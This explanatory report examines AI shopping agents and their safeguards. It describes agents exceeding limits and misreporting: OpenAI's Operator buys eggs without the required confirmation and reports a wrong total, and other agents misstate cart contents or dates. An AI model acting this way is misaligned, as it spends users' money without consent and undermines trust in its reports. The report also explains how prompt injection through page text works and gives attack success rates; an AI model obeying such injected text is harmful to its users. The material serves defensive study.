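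Real scams could be harder to spot. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, and they had to add one to about half of the sites. A careful copy of a real shop may show nothing suspicious until the goods fail to arrive. The researchers didn't compare agents with people, so the results can't show whether agents are easier to cheat than their users.

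A one-sentence reminder that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in three models. It also cut the completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common scams are:

| Share of errands that lead to a scam site | Scams avoided per 1,000 errands | Legitimate errands lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 30 |
| 10% | 24 | 27 |

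At a 1% scam rate, the user loses about 12 legitimate errands for each scam avoided. If the user loses 20 minutes per errand, as in the earlier break-even example, that is about four hours for each scam avoided. At a 10% rate, the loss is little more than 20 minutes. The reminder therefore makes more sense for unfamiliar sellers than for a shop the user already knows.

AI also makes scams cheaper to run. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models played sellers who offered a free item and asked the buyer to pay for delivery. The same models played the buyers, with personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment obtained. The 61% rate is weak evidence of how often a real shopping agent would pay, because some buyers were credulous by design.

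### How prompt injection works

The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the history of the task and the current page as one long sequence. Markers may separate these parts, but the model treats them differently only because it was trained to, so there is no guarantee that it won't treat text on a page as instructions.

Shopping agents are especially exposed because they read so much text by strangers, including product descriptions, reviews and messages from sellers. An attacker can use this text to reach the agent without owning the shop. Anthropic also lists advertisements, embedded documents and scripts that load with the page as possible routes for an attack.

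The possible harm depends on what the agent can access and do. An agent that can only read public pages might recommend the wrong hotel. One that is signed in to the user's accounts might reveal an address or a private message, and one that can pay might buy something the user didn't ask for.

### Current success rates

Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but even with a true rate of 2.3%, there would be a one-in-20 chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

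OpenAI's attack success rates for GPT-5.6, updated on 3 August 2026, are averages across its own test environments. Attacks hidden in material such as webpages and emails succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. The rates for hidden attacks are more relevant to shopping, where the attacker is usually a stranger and not the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

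Outside researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together in *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026). They sampled 1,024 tasks and made up to 64 attempts at each, starting with a fixed attack and revising it until it succeeded or they ran out of attempts. The last column covers attacks that had to change something in an application, as placing an order would.

| Model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, changing something |
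|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |

Judged by the first column alone, all four models look safe, and GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Sonnet 5. An attacker who can revise the attack succeeds much more often, and the ranking of those two models reverses. The last column is more encouraging for shoppers, at least for Sonnet 5, which was much harder to manipulate into changing something than into giving a false answer, though a false answer can be enough to send a user to the wrong hotel.

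Safeguards outside the model also affect how often attacks succeed. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

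### Why 1% per attempt matters

In late 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for its browser extension with improved safeguards. The attacker in that test combined several known techniques and adapted them, and the figure still represents a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

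1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. An attacker can also reach many people with a single page. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% follow its instructions, the attack succeeds 100 times, and if each affected user loses €290, the total loss is €29,000. A user whose agent meets one such page a year has only a 1% annual risk, so an attack can be profitable even when it fails against most users.

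Real attempts aren't independent. Given the first-attempt rates in *BrowseSafe++*, the formula predicts that attackers would succeed within 64 attempts on 73% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 27% against GPT-5.5. The actual figures were 31% and 65%. Sonnet 5 must have resisted every attempt on many tasks, while attackers gained a lot against GPT-5.5 by revising their text. Developers therefore can't work out the long-run risk from a single-attempt rate and have to test with repeated, adaptive attacks.

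### Harm outside tests

Dark patterns and scams already harm people on a large scale. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that scams cost victims $442 billion in one year, with shopping scams the most common type. Agents that visit the same websites will meet some of the same traps, but this estimate doesn't measure how much agents have lost.

In 2025, Ersoy and colleagues described prompt injection attacks as "minimally documented in real-world scenarios". They made this remark in a paper about dark patterns, not a survey of incidents, and before most of the products now on sale were released. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence of safety, because a user who finds an unwanted order may assume that the agent made an ordinary mistake. The record of what the agent read and did might be the only evidence that text on a page caused the order.

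Published attack rates measure how often an attack works once an agent meets it. They aren't enough to estimate the number of victims, which also depends on how many hostile pages agents visit.

### Defences and the errands they block

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore instructions from a page. This requires no extra check while the agent works, and may explain part of the improvement in newer models. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions, such as "enter the code we sent you" or "tick this box to keep free cancellation", and then the agent can't finish the booking.

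Agents that are harder to deceive seem to miss few legitimate tasks so far. In *ScamWorld*, GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived least often and completed 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was deceived most often and completed all of them. There were only 53 legitimate sites, so the difference is about three tasks.

A classifier can scan each page for attacks before or while the agent reads it. It catches some attacks that the model would follow, but its false alarms add up over a long errand. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and stops the agent each time, an errand with 40 scans has a 33% chance of an unnecessary interruption. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 4%. The agent can ask the user about a flagged page instead of abandoning the errand, which saves some of these errands but takes up the user's time.

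The harness can also separate trusted text from untrusted text. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted material so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting blocks few errands, but the model still reads the untrusted material and can be influenced by it. A stricter harness would not let text from a page decide where the agent sends money or personal details. But an agent has to rely on the page for some decisions. A hotel's page may legitimately direct the agent to another company's site to pay, and a strict rule would stop the booking there.

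Site restrictions use either a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist bars known bad sites and interferes with few legitimate errands, but it misses new bad sites. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. An allowlist admits only approved sites, which keeps out most fake shops but also excludes every honest shop that nobody has checked. The Lisbon errand would probably still work with an allowlist, because large booking sites list many hotels. Booking an appointment with a particular dentist would fail if the dentist's site wasn't on the list. Even an approved site can carry a hostile review or a fraudulent listing.

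The remaining defence limits what a successful attack can reach. Browsers have a same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one website from reading data on another. An agent can bypass this policy by accident, because it can read a private message in one tab and type it into a form in the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for agents. Its test attacks were designed to make an agent copy fictional private information from one page to another.

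Such a barrier would also block errands that need information from two sites, such as copying a flight number from an airline account into an airport transfer booking. The user could allow the agent to copy that one detail, or start it in a browser with no signed-in accounts and supply only the details it needs. Without those accounts, the agent can't use saved addresses or members' discounts, but an attacker has little to steal. The agent could still pay a fake hotel with a card the user has given it, so the user's approval before payment, or a mandate that caps the amount, may be the last safeguard.

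## Confirmations, supervision and spending limits

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and Operator bought a dozen for $31.43. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything. According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs there to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer and learned of the order a few minutes later from a credit card alert.

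The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip added $18.24, bringing the total to $31.43. Operator reported the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, gives the correct total and dates the incident to 7 February.

Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and introducing stricter requirements. The safeguard seems to have relied on the model to judge when confirmation was needed, so it failed when the model judged wrongly. A card that declined any charge above $10 would have stopped the order whatever the model did.

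### The forms of oversight

Developers use several kinds of oversight, and each misses different mistakes.

| Form of oversight | What triggers it | What the user sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The agent finds the request unclear | A question in the chat | Choices the agent makes without noticing |
| Plan approval | The agent is about to start | The sites and steps it intends to use | Prices and terms it finds later |
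| Takeover | A login or payment page | The browser, under the user's control | What the agent does after it regains control |
| Confirmation | The committing step | A description of the order | Errors the description leaves out |
| Live watching | A sensitive site, or the user's choice | Each click as it happens | Better options the agent never opens |
| Automatic review | Each action, or each risky one | Usually nothing, unless the review blocks something | Errors the reviewing model also makes |
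| Spending cap | A payment above the limit | A declined payment or a request for approval | Wrong orders below the limit |
| Activity log | Runs throughout the errand | A record, usually read afterwards | It can't stop an order |

### Questions and plans

An agent makes many small choices that its user never mentioned. In *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*, Gavoyannis describes ChatGPT shopping for a desk on a furniture retailer's website. ChatGPT made at least seven choices without asking, including the colour, the size, the side for the drawer and home delivery instead of collection. Many were reasonable on their own, but a buyer whose room only fits a smaller desk would have to return the one ChatGPT chose.

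Seven separate questions would be tiresome, so the agent has to judge which ones matter. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on important ones.

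Plan approval lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends time on it. In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, Claude lists the websites it will use and its approach, and the user can approve or change the plan. Claude must then ask before departing from the plan. According to Anthropic, the newer side panel has no such plan. In its manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow all actions on that website, or refuse.

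A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't yet discovered. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets users edit its plan. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The hotel errand could fail in the same way if the agent guessed the city tax.

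### Passwords and payment pages

Takeover keeps a password out of the agent's view, but the agent can still use the account afterwards. When Fowler signed in to the grocery services, Operator gained access to the cards saved there. A user who only wants to compare prices can avoid this by removing saved cards or searching without signing in. The agent then can't pay until the user provides a card.

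Each takeover also requires the user to be present. Fowler found the repeated pauses for information to be one of Operator's biggest limitations.

### What the companies require before a purchase

The current products protect the committing step in different ways.

| Product | Requirement before a purchase | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user has to place the order | The user may not notice the agent's earlier mistakes |
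| ChatGPT's remote browser | The user confirms in the chat | The confirmation request has to appear |
| Gemini's auto browse | Designed to hand payment to the user | Google doesn't guarantee that it will |
| Meta's Muse | The user approves the purchase | The user may approve a wrong order |
| Perplexity's Comet | The user gives permission | The user may approve a wrong order |
| Amazon's Auto-Buy | The user sets a target price in advance | The user may have changed their mind since |

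Anthropic's rule has become stricter. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that in an early trial of the Chrome extension, users could let Claude make a purchase by confirming it. Anthropic now bans Claude from making purchases. The ban would prevent another egg order if Claude followed it, but the user has to return to the computer to finish every errand.

The permission settings matter even when the agent can't pay. If a user chooses to always allow actions on a site, Claude still has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. But it could change the cart without asking, and the user might not notice before paying.

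### Watching the agent work

Some products, since discontinued, required the user to watch the agent during certain tasks or on certain sites. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for certain critical tasks, such as sending emails, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

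Supervising a web agent helps people avoid dark patterns, but it also narrows what they notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on 16 tasks, each with a different dark pattern. In 14 of the tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when they supervised the agent, partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Stopping it also left tasks unfinished.

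People supervising the agent said they hadn't noticed the dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who did the tasks themselves. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions without explaining them.

Participants almost always examined the agent's work when it explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order. This suggests that users do better to focus on one important decision than to watch the whole run. Watching every click also removes most of the time saving in the break-even calculation.

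### Automatic review

A second model can check the agent's actions while the user is away. In Claude's automatic mode, if the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking for permission at each step. Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. The extra checking uses more of the user's allowance. Anthropic still advises users to stay close when money is involved.

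In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal safety test of computer use. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, and the table shows the percentage that ended in a bad outcome.

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
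| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

These error rates come from difficult tasks, so they don't measure how often agents fail on everyday errands. If one errand in 100 were as difficult as these tasks and the rest were harmless, Sol's 22.0% would become 0.22% of all errands. OpenAI also ran the comparison without its usual confirmations and automatic review, a configuration it says Codex users never encounter. The Claude models ran in a generic harness, so their scores don't measure how Claude in Chrome performs with its own safeguards.

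Automatic review prevented about 80% of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra may already avoid the mistakes that are easiest for a reviewer to recognise. If so, review will add less protection as agents improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to catch. In another OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by the reviewer, even when that was possible and was the only way to complete the task.

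Independent researchers have found a large benefit from a different kind of automatic check. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records where an agent's data came from and compares each important action with the user's instructions. In one example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it copies raw invoices into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. A check of that step alone would miss the problem because the recipient and the action are both permitted.

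With one small model as the agent, the agent took forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked actions that it judged forbidden or couldn't assess, this fell to 6 runs, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. The monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions, but a web agent's harness may not be able to record everything that happens on a shop's servers.

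### How many mistakes people catch

Human approval is only useful if people notice mistakes, and in experiments they often don't.

| Study | What people checked | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39–65%, depending on the display |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Wrong answers from a web agent | 54% with either display |
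| Hossain and colleagues | Requests that broke the user's rules | 45–76%, depending on the prompt |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 39% |

The 54% comes from the published averages, which imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies each had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, so the percentages are rough.

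The last row comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people were asked to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect but passed the basic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. A user who feels sure that an order is right may likewise not have checked it well.

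Their vigilance also faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The comparison is small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but it suggests that users may check carefully after a bad order and stop checking after the next good one.

People may be worse at catching mistakes in everyday life than in these experiments, where errors were common and participants knew that checking was part of the task. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of all requests were harmful. Someone who has approved 50 correct grocery orders has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

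### Why frequent prompts fail

Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the tendency to approve requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Both studies concern agents that work with files and commands, but a shopper who sees "Allow click?" 40 times could easily form the same habit.

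"Always Allow" is a particularly poor way to reduce interruptions, because a user who chooses it to dismiss one prompt may also approve later actions they would have refused. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, notes that this option quietly extends the agent's permissions. It also finds that products tend to give the least information in the prompts people see most often.

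Approving every step also takes a long time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt. At that rate, approving 40 steps would take nearly 11 minutes, and the user could go faster only by reading less. If the user also spent two minutes briefing the agent and two checking its work, delegating a 15-minute errand would take about as long as doing it by hand.

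Too few prompts can also waste time, because an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for deciding when to ask. It weighs the time a check takes against the chance of an error and the time needed to find it and redo the work. In one example, the agent's chances of getting each of five steps right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified the first step, the method schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, but not after step 4.

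Forty-eight people tried the method on simulated tasks, including filling a shopping cart. They finished 13.5% faster with intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. But the method assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, which the other studies contradict. It also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, so any check on a purchase has to come before payment.

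For the Lisbon errand, the agent would probably need to check with the user only once before the final summary. It could show a shortlist of three rooms before it fills in any forms, then the summary before it pays. A grocery order that repeats last week's list needs only the summary.

### What a check is worth

Suppose 2% of an agent's orders are wrong, and a user who checks every order before payment catches half of the errors. Checking then prevents one mistake in every 100 orders. If each mistake takes an hour to fix, checking saves an average of 36 seconds per order, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. For a non-refundable booking, where a mistake might be as bad as losing five hours, a check of up to three minutes is worthwhile.

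An automatic reviewer that also catches half of the errors would reduce the rate to 0.5%, but only if the reviewer and the user tend to miss different mistakes. The reviewer doesn't help, for example, when both overlook the same hidden fee.

Users can also refuse good orders. With the most detailed summary in Hossain and colleagues' study, people rejected 76% of the forbidden requests and 14% of the harmless ones. At those rates, someone reviewing 100 shopping orders, two of them wrong, would stop one or two bad orders and about 14 good ones. People would probably be less suspicious if fewer requests were harmful, so both rates should be lower in practice. Refusing a good order is a small inconvenience if the user can question the agent and then approve it, but a bigger one if the agent has to start again.

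### One good summary before payment

The wording and layout of the final prompt make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 people equally among four versions, and each person made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
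| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same information, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the necessary information. The final version also began with the user's original instructions and stated the combined result of the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, so the study is stronger evidence for including the right facts than for how to arrange them.

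A summary for the hotel booking could fit on a phone screen:

- **Item:** one double room for one guest, 14–16 May 2027, two nights, no extras
- **Total:** €290 including €8 city tax; your limit is €300
- **Seller:** the hotel, through its own website
- **Refund:** free cancellation until 11 May
- **Assumption:** you didn't specify a bed type

The user can compare each line with the request without reading 40 earlier steps. If the agent had chosen the non-refundable rate, the user could spot the error in the refund line, even though the lower total looked attractive. In the final line, the agent asks the user to check a choice it made for them. For a parcel, the summary would also need the delivery address.

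The harness should copy the total and terms in the summary directly from the checkout page, since the agent's own account may be wrong. In one test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent reported adding three items to a food order when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed it. The harness should also ask again if the total or terms change after the user approves them.

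A neat summary can also make people overconfident. In the third of those studies, a new display listed the requirements and marked the ones the agent had met. People found errors faster with it but didn't find more of them, and their average confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. A tick beside "free cancellation" should therefore link to the hotel's cancellation terms, and the summary should clearly mark any condition the agent couldn't confirm.

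### Buying while the user is away

Some purchases make sense only if the agent can act without asking. For example, Amazon's Auto-Buy can place an order during a one-hour discount while the user is asleep.

Reports conflict on whether users of Google's similar service review a purchase before it is made. Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, reports that the service completes the purchase when the user's price and brand conditions are met, with no manual checkout. Google has promised that the user will always review the purchase first. Google's statement is better evidence, but users would be safer checking the settings before relying on that review.

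Whether an agent should buy without asking depends on how much a missed offer costs compared with a wrong order. Suppose an offer saves €40 and the user misses it 30% of the time because they don't answer the approval request in time. Asking first then costs the user an average of €12 per order. If asking prevents one wrong order per 100 orders, it is worthwhile only if a wrong order costs more than €1,200. A wrong order for a toaster with free returns costs far less, so the agent should buy it without asking.

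The hotel errand is different because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. If 20% of its bookings were wrong and the user caught half of those, asking for approval would prevent a wrong booking in one of every ten attempts. At €256 per wrong booking, asking would save an average of €25.60 per attempt, more than the €12 lost by asking.

Unattended buying is therefore best suited to orders that software can check against fixed rules. The user should specify the exact product, the quantity, acceptable sellers, the maximum total including delivery, and an end date. The end date prevents the agent from buying a winter coat in April because the user forgot to cancel the request. Some users already seem to favor limits on unattended buying. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants said they would use automatic approval only for low-stakes tasks.

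A spending cap also has to cover the whole errand, not just each order. With a €300 limit per order, an agent could make two €290 bookings by mistake, whereas a €300 limit on the errand would stop the second. The limit is more dependable if the payment system enforces it, since the agent may misread a total or forget an instruction. A signed mandate can record the limit in a form others can check. A cap doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong product at a price within the limit.

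### Records after the purchase

When an agent places an order without approval, the user needs prompt notice and a record of what happened. Fowler learned of the egg purchase from his card company's alert, not from Operator. An immediate alert gives the user a chance to cancel before the shop ships the goods or the free cancellation period ends.

Activity logs differ in what they record. Claude in Chrome keeps a history of the permissions a user has granted. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent kept its browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the conversation. It took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords but meant the log could omit the payment page if the user had completed that step.

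An agent's list of its actions can look complete and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a travel booking in which the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user who suspects an error is better off comparing the screenshots with the seller's confirmation than relying on the agent's description. Keeping screenshots longer makes a dispute easier to investigate, but they can contain addresses and other private details, which increases the harm if someone else gains access to the account.

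## Checkouts and payment systems built for agents

Agents make many of their mistakes, such as clicking the wrong date or adding a second bag to the cart, because they have to use pages built for people. A shop can prevent some of these mistakes by offering the agent named functions, such as "search the catalogue", "update the cart" and "place the order". Each function has a written description, a fixed list of inputs and a defined format for its results. For example, the agent can send a product code and a quantity and get back the updated cart as data, without finding a button or interpreting a screenshot.

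An agent can call these functions through a browser or directly from its own server. The browser route uses WebMCP, a proposed web standard drafted by engineers at Google and Microsoft. The shop's page registers its functions with the browser, and the agent calls them in the tab the shopper has open. Chrome has been running a trial of WebMCP since June 2026, according to *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026).

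### One purchase through WebMCP

Shopify added WebMCP functions to its standard storefronts in August 2026 and extended them to checkout on 28 September. Suppose a shopper wants one blue jumper in medium for no more than $80, including delivery. Using the functions in Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent calls `search_catalog` and receives matching products with their prices and availability.
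2. It calls `get_product` to check that the shop has the blue jumper in medium.
3. It calls `create_cart` with one jumper. If the cart already contains something, the function leaves it unchanged and returns its contents.
4. It calls `proceed_to_checkout`, which takes the shopper's tab to the checkout page. A new set of functions replaces the old one.
5. It calls `update_checkout` to enter the address, delivery option and any discount code, and reads the new total.
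6. It shows the shopper the order and the total, and asks for permission to place it.
7. Once the shopper agrees, it calls `complete_checkout`. This is the committing step.
8. It calls `get_checkout` on the "thank you" page to read the receipt.

The design prevents some of the errors that agents make on ordinary pages. The agent that bought two Coach bags had clicked "Add to cart" twice. Shopify's `update_cart` function replaces the whole cart with the list the agent sends, so an agent that sends a one-bag list twice still has one bag in the cart. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the function makes no change and returns the current contents.

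The checkout functions also don't let the agent change the items or enter a new card number. The agent can use a card saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's digital wallet, or it can enter a guest's billing address and let the shopper choose how to pay. If the bank asks for a security check, the shopper has to complete it.

The weakest part may be the confirmation in step 6. McSaveney reports that Shopify's documentation requires agent developers to show the buyer the order and get permission. If the shop relies on developers to follow this rule, a badly built agent could call `complete_checkout` without asking, much as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

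Shopify's cart functions trigger the same page responses as a shopper's click, so an agent may still run into obstacles such as a panel of extra offers. According to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, the functions don't work for business-to-business orders or carts with goods from another shop. The shopper also has to handle anything an added app requires at checkout. The text that the functions return can contain prompt injections, so Shopify tells developers to treat it as data, never as instructions.

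### How much the functions help

Shopify compared the two methods on its own test shops, with 60 checkouts each. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) gives these results:

| | WebMCP functions | Operating the page |
|---|---|---|
| Completed checkouts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Average time | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |

The functions also cost 58% less to use. The difference in completed checkouts could easily be due to chance, and even 60 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. The difference in speed is more convincing, but saving 17 seconds matters little to someone doing something else meanwhile. The lower cost may matter more, because it could make small purchases worth delegating. The test covered only the checkout, so it can't show whether the agent would have chosen the right product.

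Shopify also offers functions that an agent can call from its own server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Shopify recommends this method unless the agent already works in the buyer's browser. On 13 October it launched Shop MCP, which lets agents search more than a billion products, build a cart and open the merchant's checkout. The shopper must approve the amount and payment method before the order can go through, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

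### Common languages for shops and agents

If every shop defined its own functions, developers would have to adapt their agents to each one. Two open standards try to prevent this.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google introduced in January 2026, standardises how an agent finds out what a shop can do and how the two carry out a purchase. Each shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, listing its functions, their versions and the payment methods it accepts. The agent provides a similar profile, and the shop selects the functions that both support. An agent can therefore deal with a shop it has never used, without registering first. According to UCP's *Core Concepts*, the standard covers carts, checkouts, discounts, delivery and order updates, and now hotel bookings and food orders.

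The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) comes from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. It standardises product feeds, carts, checkout sessions and how an agent passes a buyer's payment details to a seller, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Merchants decide which agents to accept and can keep their payment processor if it supports the protocol. As with UCP, the merchant remains the seller, so the buyer's contract is with the shop, not the company that runs the agent. Stripe supports both standards, which overlap heavily. It joined UCP's governing council in April, alongside Google and Shopify, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*.

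A shared standard can also help prevent duplicate orders. Li's agents often ordered twice when their first order was still in progress. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines a status for this, "complete in progress", during which the agent must not submit a new order. The agent can ask the shop for the current status, and the shop's answer is authoritative.

Under another status, the agent must hand the checkout to the buyer through a link. A shop might use this status when the buyer has to choose a delivery time, or when the shop requires a person to review any order over $500. By default, UCP requires the buyer to complete every purchase by hand. An agent can complete a purchase only if it and the shop both support signed mandates.

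### A token in place of the card number

An agent that knows a card number could use it anywhere, for any amount up to the card's limit. A payment token works only within limits set in advance, so a mistake or a successful attack can do less damage. ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how this works in ChatGPT:

1. The buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT.
2. When the buyer checks out, OpenAI sends the payment details and a set of limits to the merchant's payment processor.
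3. The processor stores the details and returns a token that works for one payment.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant with the instruction to complete the checkout.
5. The merchant uses the token to charge the buyer through its processor.

The limits include a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, a merchant and a particular checkout session, according to the payments company Eco. The agent never receives the card number, and the processor refuses any charge outside the limits.

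On the hotel errand, a token that allows one payment of up to €300 to one hotel would block a charge for a second booking, and a scammer couldn't use it at another hotel. But it would still pay for the €256 non-refundable room, because the processor checks the amount and not the cancellation terms.

### What the user and the merchant sign

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds digital signatures as evidence of what the user agreed to buy. The signatures show who approved a document and whether it has changed since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which authorises the agent to place a particular order, and a payment mandate, which authorises it to pay for that order.

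If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The merchant prepares the final order, signs it and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's order, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the order, the code no longer matches.
3. A trusted screen, such as one in a wallet app, shows the order and payment to the user, who approves and signs both mandates. Ordinary software has to run this screen, not a language model, so the agent can't alter what the user sees.
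4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet or other company that holds the user's payment details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment credential, such as a token.
5. The agent sends the credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches the order it signed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue receipts.

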